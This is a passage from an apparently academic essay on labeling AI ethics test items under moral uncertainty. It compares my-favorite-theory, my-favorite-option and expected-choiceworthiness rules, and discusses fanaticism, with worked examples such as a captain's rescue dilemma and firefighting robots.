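where P(t) is the share of people in group t and V_t(a) is the value of a according to that group. With credences in place of shares and choiceworthiness in place of value, this is the credence-weighted average used to maximize expected choiceworthiness.

The choices came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport schemes, for 1,584 choices in all. Each scheme raised or lowered four things: the yearly car tax by 300 euros, the daily commute by 20 minutes, the yearly number of serious injuries by 100 and the yearly number of deaths by five. The team settled on three groups:

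- The "financially-driven", 14% of the population, for whom only the tax had a statistically significant effect.
- The "want-it-all's", 65%, who wanted improvements on all four counts and cared most about injuries.
- The "efficient", 22%, who cared most about travel time.

The team chose three groups because more would have been hard to interpret, although a standard statistical criterion was still improving at four. Here too, someone had to decide how long the list should be.

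They then compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for society. The "morally certain" one treated everyone as a single group, and the "morally uncertain" one used the three groups. Both systems ranked the original 16 schemes the same way. When given 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies, the systems disagreed on 85 (1.7%). In one of these, the certain system chose a policy that saved time but led to deaths, and the uncertain system chose a safer, more expensive one.

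Each group's value for a policy is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, so averaging the groups' values gives another weighted sum of those consequences. The "uncertain" system therefore behaves exactly like a single group with averaged priorities. Disagreements were rare because these priorities happened to be close to those of the "certain" system, so the two differed only when the policies were nearly tied. A theory with an absolute prohibition, such as one against trading a life for any amount of saved time, can't be written as a weighted sum like this. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often moral uncertainty would matter between theories that differ as much as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics.

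Martinho and colleagues decline to match their groups with moral theories, and doing so would be hard. A commuter who votes for a lower car tax may want the money without believing that morality requires low taxes. A tester also couldn't work out what the "efficient" group's view implies about the captain's daughter, because the model describes only that group's priorities among tax, time, injuries and deaths. Using the method for relevance labels would require collecting people's choices on many pairs of moral cases. The result would describe how people divide over those cases, which is useful if the aim is to represent the public.

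### Credences that change with the case

So far, each theory has had the same credence in every case. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should depend on the circumstances. For example, utilitarianism requires predictions, and a small robot in a burning building may predict badly. A rule such as "save anyone in immediate danger" needs no predictions, so it should get more weight in that setting.

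In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can put out the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. One version uses two theories. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, gives the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. It gives the left room 4, by calculation, and the right room 3, by a rule about saving lives. The left room scores higher under both theories.

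The starting credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory. For each room, Szabo and Modgil multiply each credence by a reliability factor, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The factor is 1 for the two-level theory's judgment of the right room, which rests on a rule, and 0.1 for the other three judgments, which depend on the robot's predictions. For the left room, the credences fall to 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, they become 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

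| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The right room wins, although both theories prefer the left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. A weighted average with fixed credences can't violate this principle. In this example, it would give the left room 2.2 and the right room 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

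Szabo and Modgil trace the violation to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. In the well-known case of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate. More women had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories are like departments and the credences are like the numbers of applicants. The right room gets most of its score from the theory that gives high scores to both rooms. Szabo and Modgil think the violation shows the limits of combining theories without regard to context, and they don't consider it a defect.

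But the result depends on where the two-level theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, the left room gets 1 and the right room gets 0. The left room still scores higher by the same margin, but the weighted averages are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the violation disappears. With fixed credences, such a shift would change both rooms' averages by the same amount, so it could never change the ranking. Unless a score of zero has a definite meaning shared by the theories, letting credences vary between options makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Also, the robot's uncertainty is about a fact, namely whether the blockade will last. A utilitarian would normally handle that by averaging over the possible outcomes when scoring the left room, without becoming less confident in utilitarianism.

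A related problem arises if the credences stay fixed within each version of a test item but differ between the two versions. Take the daughter version of the captain's case, again with credences of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in the other two theories together. The weighted average margin is +0.1, in favor of the strangers. Suppose the tester adds that the captain has only seconds to decide, and halves the weight of utilitarianism because hasty predictions are unreliable. After rescaling, utilitarianism's credence is 0.25, and the weighted average margin drops to −0.125, in favor of the daughter. The tester would then label the time pressure "relevant", although it didn't change any theory's margin.

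Both versions of an item should therefore use the same credences. Using one set across the whole test also prevents builders from adjusting the credences item by item to get the labels they expected. On its own, a single set doesn't suit people who trust duty-based ethics on family matters and utilitarianism on public spending. A tester can accommodate them by adding a hybrid theory with its own credence and working out what it implies in each case.

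### The neutrality objection

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregating people's moral views does not avoid taking sides. Someone must still make moral decisions about who counts, how to collect and weigh their views, and which procedure to use. Aggregation only "relocates" the commitments, often to where they are harder to see. This argument is relevant to credence weighting, which can also look like a way to avoid taking sides.

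Their example is a system that decides whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Two features favor leaving it up, the photograph's public domain status and its historical importance, and one counts against it, the child's dignity. Censoring it has one feature in its favor and one against. If an option needs at least two favorable features to be permissible, only leaving the post up is permissible, but if a single unfavorable feature is enough to rule an option out, neither is. The facts and the judgments about each feature are the same in both cases, so the different verdicts come from the rule for combining them.

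Each source of credences favors some people or traditions over others. The PhilPapers figures count only the views of English-speaking academics. Equal weights favor whichever tradition has the most entries on the list, and the Dutch choice data give 14% of the weight to people who mainly wanted a lower car tax. Each of these may be defensible, but only with a moral or philosophical argument.

The objection also leads to a regress. Philosophers disagree about the combining rules as well as the theories. If a tester is unsure whether to follow the most credible theory or to maximize expected choiceworthiness, consistency might require assigning credences to these rules too. But the tester would then need another rule to combine their results, and could be unsure about that rule as well, and so on.

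Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, had language models make this choice themselves. Before judging a case, a model selects the considerations it finds most fitting from a menu of 37, which the team compiled with the moral philosopher Peter Railton. Five are listed under "Moral Uncertainty". The model can pick the most defensible framework and reason only within it, much like the "my favorite theory" method. It can also assign credibility to the competing theories and choose the most probable answer, maximize expected value, compare several frameworks without a common measure, or choose the option with the least harmful outcome. It may select several of these five, or none, and the instructions contain no rule for deciding between them.

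The selections were only moderately stable. Over the whole menu, repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.468 and different models at 0.259, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Including the entry about the most probable answer raised a small model's score on English cases by 9.6 points, while the moral uncertainty entries as a group lowered its scores in Korean and Chinese. The team attributes the drop to a Confucian emphasis on definite obligations, but this is speculative. The benchmark pairs each dilemma with a character whose values fix the expected answer, so a higher score shows that the model read the character better, not which rule is right for someone who doesn't know which values are correct. Leaving the choice of rule to the model doesn't end the regress, because the stopping point then depends on the model, the language and the run.

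Test builders, like anyone who reasons, have to stop justifying their assumptions somewhere. The best reply to both objections is that builders can state openly where they stopped. Baum and Slavkovik themselves say that, without agreement on moral principles, the best we can aim for is a process with explicit assumptions that is open to scrutiny and revision. Declared credences allow this. Someone who thinks 0.4 is far too much for utilitarianism can put in 0.1, recompute the labels and see which ones change, and builders can do the same over a range of credences before they publish. This is much harder with labels from a panel or a language model that only answers "irrelevant".

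Readers can recompute the labels with their own credences only if the builders publish each theory's verdict and margin for every item, along with the original credences. Changing a credence then takes a few seconds. Adding a theory that the builders left out takes much longer, because someone has to apply it to every item.

### A working set of credences

Suppose the tester declares a credence of 0.40 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in duty-based ethics and 0.25 in virtue ethics. These numbers are useful for comparing methods because duty-based ethics and virtue ethics together have 0.60, so they can outweigh utilitarianism when they agree. The numbers don't come from a survey, and the PhilPapers figures would put virtue ethics first.

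In the captain's case, the other two theories both put the daughter first, each with a margin of −0.5, while utilitarianism has a margin of +1. If c is the credence in utilitarianism, the average margin in the daughter version is c − 0.5(1 − c), or 1.5c − 0.5, which is zero when c is 1/3. At 0.40, kinship is irrelevant, as before. Equal weights produce a tie. If consequentialism is read as utilitarianism, either set of rescaled PhilPapers figures puts c a little below 1/3, and kinship becomes relevant.

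## Labeling by the most credible theory or the most credible answer

Under my favorite theory (MFT), an option is acceptable if and only if the theory with the highest credence permits it. My favorite option (MFO) picks the option most likely to be permissible, found by adding up the credences of the theories that permit each option. Neither rule uses margins, so a tester needs only the credences and each theory's verdicts.

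In the captain's case, with credences of 0.40 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in duty-based ethics and 0.25 in virtue ethics, the two rules give opposite labels. MFT uses utilitarianism, which favors saving the two strangers in both versions, so kinship is labeled irrelevant. Under MFO, saving the two has a credence of 1 in the stranger version, but saving the daughter has a credence of 0.60 in the daughter version, so the verdict changes and kinship is labeled relevant.

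With these credences, any two theories together outweigh the third, so MFO is a majority vote among the three. The exact credences don't affect the label unless one of them exceeds 0.5. If utilitarianism had a credence of 0.51, MFO and MFT would give the same label on every item where each theory has a definite answer.

### A test of one theory

If utilitarianism is the most credible theory, with a credence of 0.40, a tester who labels a thousand items by MFT gives them the same labels as a convinced utilitarian would. The labels would not change if the credence were 0.99. A high score shows that a model agrees with utilitarianism, and a model that faithfully follows duty-based ethics loses a point on every item where the two theories differ. It would be misleading to advertise such a test as taking moral uncertainty into account.

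The tester must also accept labels that are probably wrong by the tester's own credences. In the captain's case, the MFT label has a 0.60 chance of being wrong. Takeshita and colleagues report a similar point from Bogosian, that a judgment based on only one moral theory is unlikely to be right when theories disagree widely.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call MFT "admirably easy to apply". A test builder using it works out one theory's judgment on each item instead of three. MFT also avoids comparing how much is at stake according to different theories, which Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argued cannot be done. Gracely imagines an action that the most plausible ethical system modestly supports and a less plausible one strongly condemns. In Gracely's view, one should act on the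 most defensible system, even though refraining may seem safer, because the two systems' conceptions of ethics are too different for anyone to weigh support in one against condemnation in the other. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) develops this position.

MFT also has an advantage if the tester wants every label in the test set to be right. If one of the three theories is correct and each pair of them disagrees on at least one item, the MFT labels have a 0.40 chance of all being right, and no other set of labels has a better chance. The MFO labels may have no chance of all being right, because the majority can go against each theory on a different item. But test scores are averages over many items, so it is better to maximize the expected number of correct labels, which MFO does by picking the label most likely to be right on each item.

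MFT also needs a rule for ties. In an example from *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018), John has 50% credence in a pro-choice view and 50% in a radical pro-life view. If MFT lets him follow either, it permits him to sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version therefore forbids following a tied theory if one has violated it more recently than another tied theory. A tester with equal credences in three theories could then label the first contested item either way, but would soon have to stick to one theory for the rest of the set.

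Their version also uses the next most credible theory when the most credible one permits every option. If the captain's first boat held only one stranger, utilitarianism would permit either rescue, so the label would follow duty-based ethics, which favors rescuing the daughter. The less credible theories affect the labels only in such ties.

### Splitting a theory

MFT depends heavily on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism. This person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favorite theory. MFT can therefore require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong, even when the person is 90% sure that an alternative is permissible.

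Labeling by the most credible theory depends on how the tester divides up the theories. Suppose the tester splits utilitarianism into a version that adds up everyone's well-being and a version that averages it, with a credence of 0.20 in each. Duty-based ethics, at 0.35, is then the most credible theory, so kinship becomes relevant in the captain's case, even though both versions of utilitarianism still favor saving the two. MFO avoids this problem because it adds the credences of both versions, for a total of 0.40 behind saving the two.

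Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if you are sure they will prescribe the same option in every choice you ever face, and as two otherwise. MacAskill and Ord think this makes matters worse, because real people would then have a tiny credence even in their favorite theory. In their example, Tracy can distribute resources unequally for a larger total benefit or equally for a slightly smaller one. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she doesn't know exactly how much more. Her credence is 1% in each of 98 versions, which disagree only in rare cases, and 2% in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism therefore counts as her favorite theory, so under MFT she should choose the unequal distribution, even though the equal one is better according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

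In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) answers that this objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is MFO, which has serious problems of its own. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a correct way to group theories, and MFT can use it.

The second part of this answer is incomplete because nobody has supplied the correct grouping. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider a proposal to group theories whose choiceworthiness can be compared and follow the most credible group. If none of Tracy's theories can be compared with one another, each is its own group, and utilitarianism wins again with 2% credence.

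Gustafsson and Torpman's counting rule can make an item's label depend on which other items are in the test set, which it should not. Suppose the tester treats the items as the only situations that matter. If the captain's case is the only item, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics never disagree, so they count as one theory with a credence of 0.60, and kinship is labeled "relevant". Now suppose the tester adds a version in which the lone person is the captain's niece. Duty-based ethics might favor saving the two strangers, because parents have special duties only to their own children, while virtue ethics might favor saving the niece, because a loving relative wouldn't leave her. The two theories would then count separately, so utilitarianism would have the highest credence, at 0.40, and the label on the original item would change to "irrelevant".

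### Ignoring what is at stake

MFT and MFO both ignore how strongly a theory favors its verdict. MacAskill and Ord describe someone deciding whether to seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. The person has 51% credence that harming is no worse than allowing harm, which would make refraining slightly wrong, and 49% credence that harming is worse, which would make going ahead gravely wrong. Both rules recommend going ahead, which MacAskill and Ord consider reckless.

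In the captain's case, MFO would likewise still label kinship relevant if the two margins in favor of the daughter were −0.01 instead of −0.5. The label from maximizing expected choiceworthiness depends on the size of those margins.

Both rules also forbid compromises. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, a doctor named Susan can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. The whole drug would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the drug is only slightly wrong on either view, but MFT and MFO both forbid it because neither view ranks it first. This matters less for a yes-or-no label, which has no middle option.

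Gustafsson points out that these objections rely on comparing stakes across theories, so they fail if Gracely is right that such comparisons make no sense. Besides, a relevance label is partly a claim about which features affect the right verdict, and someone who only wants the claim most likely to be true has no reason to look at margins. But companies may also use the labels to train models, and a wrong label can then do more harm on some items than on others.

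### Gustafsson's argument about sequences of choices

Although he co-wrote the 2014 defense, Gustafsson now rejects MFT for a reason that requires no comparison between theories. Imagine someone with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, A and B. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but this person hasn't read it and thinks it equally likely to support either. Reading it will raise the person's credence in the theory it supports to 0.6. After that, the person will choose between a bold option and a safe one, whose values depend on what the paper turned out to support:

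| The paper supports | Option | Value according to A | Value according to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| A | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| B | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| B | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports, A or B, becomes the favorite, and according to that theory the bold option is better by 5 to 4. Anyone who follows MFT will therefore choose the bold option.

Before the person reads the paper, the probability that it will support A if A is correct is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6, by Bayes' rule. Always choosing the bold option then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The calculation for B is the same. More generally, if the credence rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, the bold plan is worth 3 + 4ε according to each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

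So the person knows in advance that the plan MFT requires has a lower expected value than the safe plan, whichever theory is correct. Gustafsson's principle is that one should never follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value according to every theory one has some credence in. The principle compares plans only within a theory, so a defender of MFT can't dismiss the argument as Gracely would dismiss the objection about stakes.

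A defender of MFT could apply it to whole plans at the start and then stick to the chosen plan. MFT would then not require the plan of always choosing the bold option, since neither theory recommends it. Gustafsson replies that this means ignoring moral evidence that arrives later, and that nothing makes the starting point special. The argument also works without the odd assumption that the paper's conclusion determines which choice comes up. In a more complicated version, a separate chance event determines this, and the plan MFT requires is worth 5 + 3ε according to each theory, where ε is below 1/3, while an alternative is worth 6.

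Gustafsson shows that the argument also applies to MFO, the Borda rule (which scores options by rank) and two methods that rescale each theory's values, including variance normalization, when they are applied only to the options currently available. Without a comparison of stakes, each choice looks like a disagreement between two theories, one slightly more credible than the other, and it is hard to justify anything except following the more credible one.

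If the exchange rates between the theories' values stay fixed, maximizing expected choiceworthiness never favors a plan over one that is better according to every theory, because a plan's overall expected value is a weighted sum of its expected values according to each theory. Gustafsson concedes that the exchange rates may be arbitrary, but he thinks the rule might still be the best one available.

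### From choices to batches of labels

MFT goes wrong in Gustafsson's example because the favorite theory changes depending on what the person learns. A tester who labels a whole batch with one set of credences follows the same theory throughout. No other set of labels is better according to that theory, so none can be better according to every theory. The argument therefore doesn't count against MFT for a single test set with fixed credences.

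If the credences vary from item to item, as Szabo and Modgil recommend, MFT can choose labels that are worse in total according to both theories, which counts against it. Suppose A is more credible on the first item and B on the second, and the values in the table measure how good it is to publish each label. MFT then selects the bold label both times, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6 according to each theory, when two safe labels would have given 8. Updating the credences between releases of a test can cause a similar problem.

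MFO can fail even with fixed credences. Suppose there are three theories and three items, with a different theory in the minority on each item. The majority's label is better by 1 according to the two theories that favor it and worse by 5 according to the third. Over the three items, the MFO labels score 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 relative to the opposite labels on each theory, so reversing all three labels would be better according to every theory. This can't happen if the tester counts every correct label equally, because MFO then maximizes the expected number of correct labels. But it can happen in a test that includes both white lies and lifeboat dilemmas, if the items differ enough in importance.

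MacAskill and Ord describe a related problem in which MFO leads someone through a series of exchanges to a worse result. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories and starts with option A. The theories rank her four options as follows:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory 1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

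Two of the three theories favor swapping A for B, two favor swapping B for C, and two favor swapping C for A′. If someone offers her these swaps in turn and she follows MFO, she accepts each one and ends up with A′, which is worse than A according to all three theories.

Labels don't involve exchanges, but they can contradict one another for much the same reason. Consider the captain's case with three possible people in the second boat: a stranger, the niece and the daughter. Utilitarianism favors the two strangers in the first boat every time, duty-based ethics makes an exception only for the daughter, and virtue ethics makes one for both the niece and the daughter. If the tester adds up credences in each theory's relevance judgment, MFO gives these labels:

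| Pair | Credence that kinship changes the verdict | MFO label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger and niece | 0.25 | Irrelevant |
| Niece and daughter | 0.35 | Irrelevant |
| Stranger and daughter | 0.60 | Relevant |

No model can satisfy all three labels. If its verdict is the same for the stranger and the niece, and the same for the niece and the daughter, it must also be the same for the stranger and the daughter.

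The tester can avoid the contradiction by applying MFO to the verdicts first and deriving the labels from them. The credence in saving the two strangers is 1 in the stranger version, 0.75 in the niece version and 0.40 in the daughter version, so the verdict changes only between the niece and the daughter. That pair gets the label "relevant", even though the tester has a credence of 0.65 that the correct verdict is the same in both versions.

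## Labeling by expected choiceworthiness

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes into account how much is at stake according to each theory as well as how credible the theory is. To apply it, one multiplies each theory's choiceworthiness score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

EC(a) = p₁ · CW₁(a) + p₂ · CW₂(a) + … + pₙ · CWₙ(a)

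Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to that theory. When there are only two options, averaging the margins gives the same answer. In the captain's case, with credences of 0.40 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in duty-based ethics and 0.25 in virtue ethics, the expected margins are:

- stranger version: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.00
- daughter version: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.10

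Both expected margins are positive, so the captain should save the two strangers in either version, and the tester labels kinship irrelevant. Yet 60% of the credence is in theories on which kinship changes the verdict. Utilitarianism prevails in the daughter version because its margin is twice the size of the other two theories' margins. If their margins were −0.7 instead of −0.5, the expected margin would be −0.02 and the label would be "relevant". The label also doesn't show how close the decision is, since replacing the stranger with the daughter removes nine tenths of the expected margin.

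The calculation makes sense only if the three theories' numbers are on a common scale. MacAskill and Ord defend MEC only for cases where such a scale exists.

### Arguments for averaging

One argument for MEC is that it accounts for stakes, which it would be reckless to ignore. MacAskill and Ord also argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, for which the standard rule is to maximize expected value. One objection is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to say there is a 40% chance that utilitarianism is true. They reply that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is 7.

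They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to order chicken. Test builders are often in her position. When two experts disagree about whether Anika's job as a nurse matters, they may disagree about what nurses know, about what nurses owe their relatives, or both.

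Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, give a mathematical argument for the weighted sum. They adapt a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about the welfare of groups, putting moral theories in place of the group's members. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each theory ranks gambles between outcomes in a way that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility.
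- The decision-maker's own ranking also satisfies them.
- If every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the decision-maker.

It follows that the decision-maker must be maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with no negative weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. As Hänni and Popper point out, MFT also satisfies it, by giving one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0. But the theorem does rule out changing the weights from one choice to the next. Suppose a tester sides with theory A on an item where A has 1 unit at stake and B has 2, and then sides with B on an item where each has 1 unit at stake. The first choice requires A's weight to be at least double B's, and the second requires B's to be at least equal to A's, which is impossible unless both weights are zero. A tester who settles contested items one at a time by intuition can easily end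 up with labels that no single set of weights would justify.

### Very small effects

So far the label has depended on whether the verdict changes. A test in which models list reasons needs labels for which reasons are relevant, and a tester might extend MEC to these by calling a feature relevant whenever it changes the expected margin. That change is the sum of the changes in each theory's margin, weighted by the credence in the theory. It is nonzero whenever the feature changes the margin of at least one theory with positive credence, unless effects in opposite directions cancel exactly.

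In the case of the tenant who has broken a neighbor's window, an edit might move the accident from Thursday to Saturday. A tester might have a credence of 0.001 in a religious ethic on which offering to pay for damage on the Sabbath is slightly wrong. If the change of day lowers that theory's margin by 0.5, it lowers the expected margin by 0.0005. The tester must then label the day relevant, and a model that doesn't list it loses a point. If the tester considers enough theories, hardly any feature would count as irrelevant.

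MacAskill and Ord welcome this sensitivity in decisions. In their example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't certain. They think she should order the risotto, because it is better according to one view and worse according to none. This seems right for Jane, since she loses nothing by ordering it. But a "relevant" label based on a credence of 0.001 marks down models that are almost certainly correct.

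The tester could ignore changes below some cutoff, such as 0.05. But no particular cutoff stands out as correct, and 0.05 is meaningful only if the theories share a scale.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a judge is sentencing a man for armed robbery, and the second version of the case adds that his parents abused him as a child. On a desert theory, which matches punishment to blame, the abuse makes him less blameworthy, so the right sentence falls from ten years to seven. On a prevention theory, which sets sentences to stop further crimes, the abuse is a sign that he may offend again, so the right sentence rises from ten years to thirteen. If each theory's choiceworthiness falls with the square of the distance from its ideal sentence, MEC picks the credence-weighted average of the two ideals, which at equal credences is ten years in both versions. The tester therefore labels the abuse irrelevant,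 although it changes the right sentence on both theories.

A model that ignores the abuse and answers "ten years" both times will pass this item. A model that lowers the sentence to seven years or raises it to thirteen will fail, although each of these answers is exactly right according to one of the theories. As a claim about what matters, the label "irrelevant" is false according to every theory the tester takes seriously, even though ten years may be a sensible compromise for a judge who can't decide between them, like splitting the drug between the human and the chimpanzee. MEC is a rule for choosing what to do, and the best choice can stay the same even when everyone agrees that the situation has changed in an important way.

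Effects rarely cancel exactly, but they can come close. With credences of 0.6 in the desert theory and 0.4 in the prevention theory, the sentence falls from 10 years to 9.4. A cutoff that ignores small changes solves the problem of tiny credences but makes this one worse, because a tester who uses it would still call the abuse irrelevant. One remedy for reason relevance is to average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction. The abuse then scores three years, while a detail that neither theory counts scores zero.

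van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, objects more generally that nobody can justify an MEC result by giving the moral reasons behind it. In his example, a government considers three responses to a pandemic, with invented scores:

| Theory | Credence | No lockdown | Partial lockdown | Full lockdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
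| Social justice | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Libertarianism | 0.2 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 26 | 26 | 31 |

Full lockdown wins by 31 to 26, but he thinks public decisions need to be justified with reasons, so a citizen who asks why the schools are closed is owed more than a comparison of scores. He recommends deliberation that looks for a coherent overall view.

The objection applies to public tests too. A company whose model fails the captain item can fairly ask why kinship doesn't matter, and the tester can answer only with the margin, 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Publishing the margins would show how the tester got the label, but it wouldn't give the company a moral reason to accept the label.

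### Fanaticism

Suppose the tester has a credence of 0.8 in one theory and 0.2 in another, and both have a margin of +1 in the first version of an item. The edit leaves the first theory's margin unchanged but lowers the second's to −10. The expected margin becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the verdict changes and the tester labels the feature relevant, even though it makes no difference according to the theory with the higher credence. Any margin below −4 for the second theory would also have changed the verdict. If the second theory had a credence of only 0.01, its margin would have to be below −99.

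A minority theory can also make a feature irrelevant. MacAskill and Ord discuss Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. A test item might describe a child who costs $3,400 to save and is either in front of you or in a distant country. On the commonsense view, you must pay in the first version but may keep the money in the second. MacAskill and Ord estimate that at least ten times as much is at stake in giving if Singer is right as in keeping the money if he is wrong. Even a credence of 0.1 in his view then favors giving, since 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. The verdict is therefore the same in both versions, so the tester labels distance irrelevant despite having a credence of 0.9 in a view on which it matters.

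Philosophers call it fanaticism when theories with very low credence control decisions because they assign enormous stakes. Whether a credence of 0.1 or 0.2 is low enough to count is debatable, since the purpose of MEC is to give weight to stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define the problem precisely without choosing a cutoff. They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the final ranking. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

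In one example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right room holds one person in immediate danger, and the left room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a duty-based theory with a credence of 0.01, they score −10,000 and −1,000, because the theory includes a nearly absolute rule about saving people in immediate danger. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room even though the left room scores higher under the theory with 99% of the credence.

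### Replies to fanaticism

The problem is worse with absolute prohibitions. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If this theory treats lying as infinitely bad, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten people die.

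They reject two replies from the philosopher Jacob Ross. The first is to accept the result, but Doug should also have some small credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options would then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and MEC could never recommend anything. The second is to give such theories a credence of zero or an infinitely small one. With a credence of zero, no evidence could ever change one's mind. Even an infinitely small credence seems overconfident, given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views.

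MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. A tiny chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven would also overwhelm every other consideration, and they know of no fully satisfactory solution. They expect the same solution to work for both problems. This is a fair defense of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't help a tester who has to publish labels now.

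They also offer two replies specific to moral theories. The first is that an absolute prohibition may only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another. Doug could then use the Borda rule, under which he should lie. But ranks discard information about stakes. In van de Poel's lockdown example, suppose each theory's top-ranked option gets 3 points, the second 2 and the last 1. The weighted scores are then 1.7 for no lockdown, 2.3 for a partial lockdown and 2.0 for a full one. The partial lockdown now wins, although it tied for last when the sizes of the differences between options counted.

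The other reply concerns how to match the two theories' scales. If they agree on the value of a life, the lie is infinitely bad by comparison. If they agree on how bad a lie is, then under utilitarianism saving ten lives is 100 times as good as the lie is bad, so the net gain is 99 times the badness of the lie, and the absolutist theory can treat lives as tiebreakers. MacAskill and Ord find the first match more natural, but they recommend dividing one's credence between the two. Doug should then lie if his credence in utilitarianism under the second match is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

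Szabo and colleagues propose changing the rule instead. For each option, their trimmed mean leaves out the theories with the highest and lowest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end. They prove that this prevents fanaticism by theories with a total credence of k or less, but not by theories with more. With k = 0.1, the robot enters the left room. The captain's case is unaffected, because every theory there has a credence above 0.1.

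Their other proposal, the highest median, picks the option with the best credence-weighted median score. It is never fanatical, but if one theory has a credence above 0.5, it ignores all the others, whatever is at stake. Suppose also that every theory gives a score of zero to saving the one person in the captain's case. The median score for saving the two is then −0.5 in the daughter version, so the captain should save the daughter and kinship becomes relevant. With two options, one of them fixed at zero, the highest median always gives the same answer as MFO, except in ties. Szabo and colleagues lean toward moderate trimming.

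Whichever rule testers use, they can check for fanaticism by recomputing each label with one theory left out at a time. If removing a theory with a credence of 0.02 changes a label, the label depends almost entirely on the size of the choiceworthiness values someone assigned under that theory.

### Treating the label as the choice

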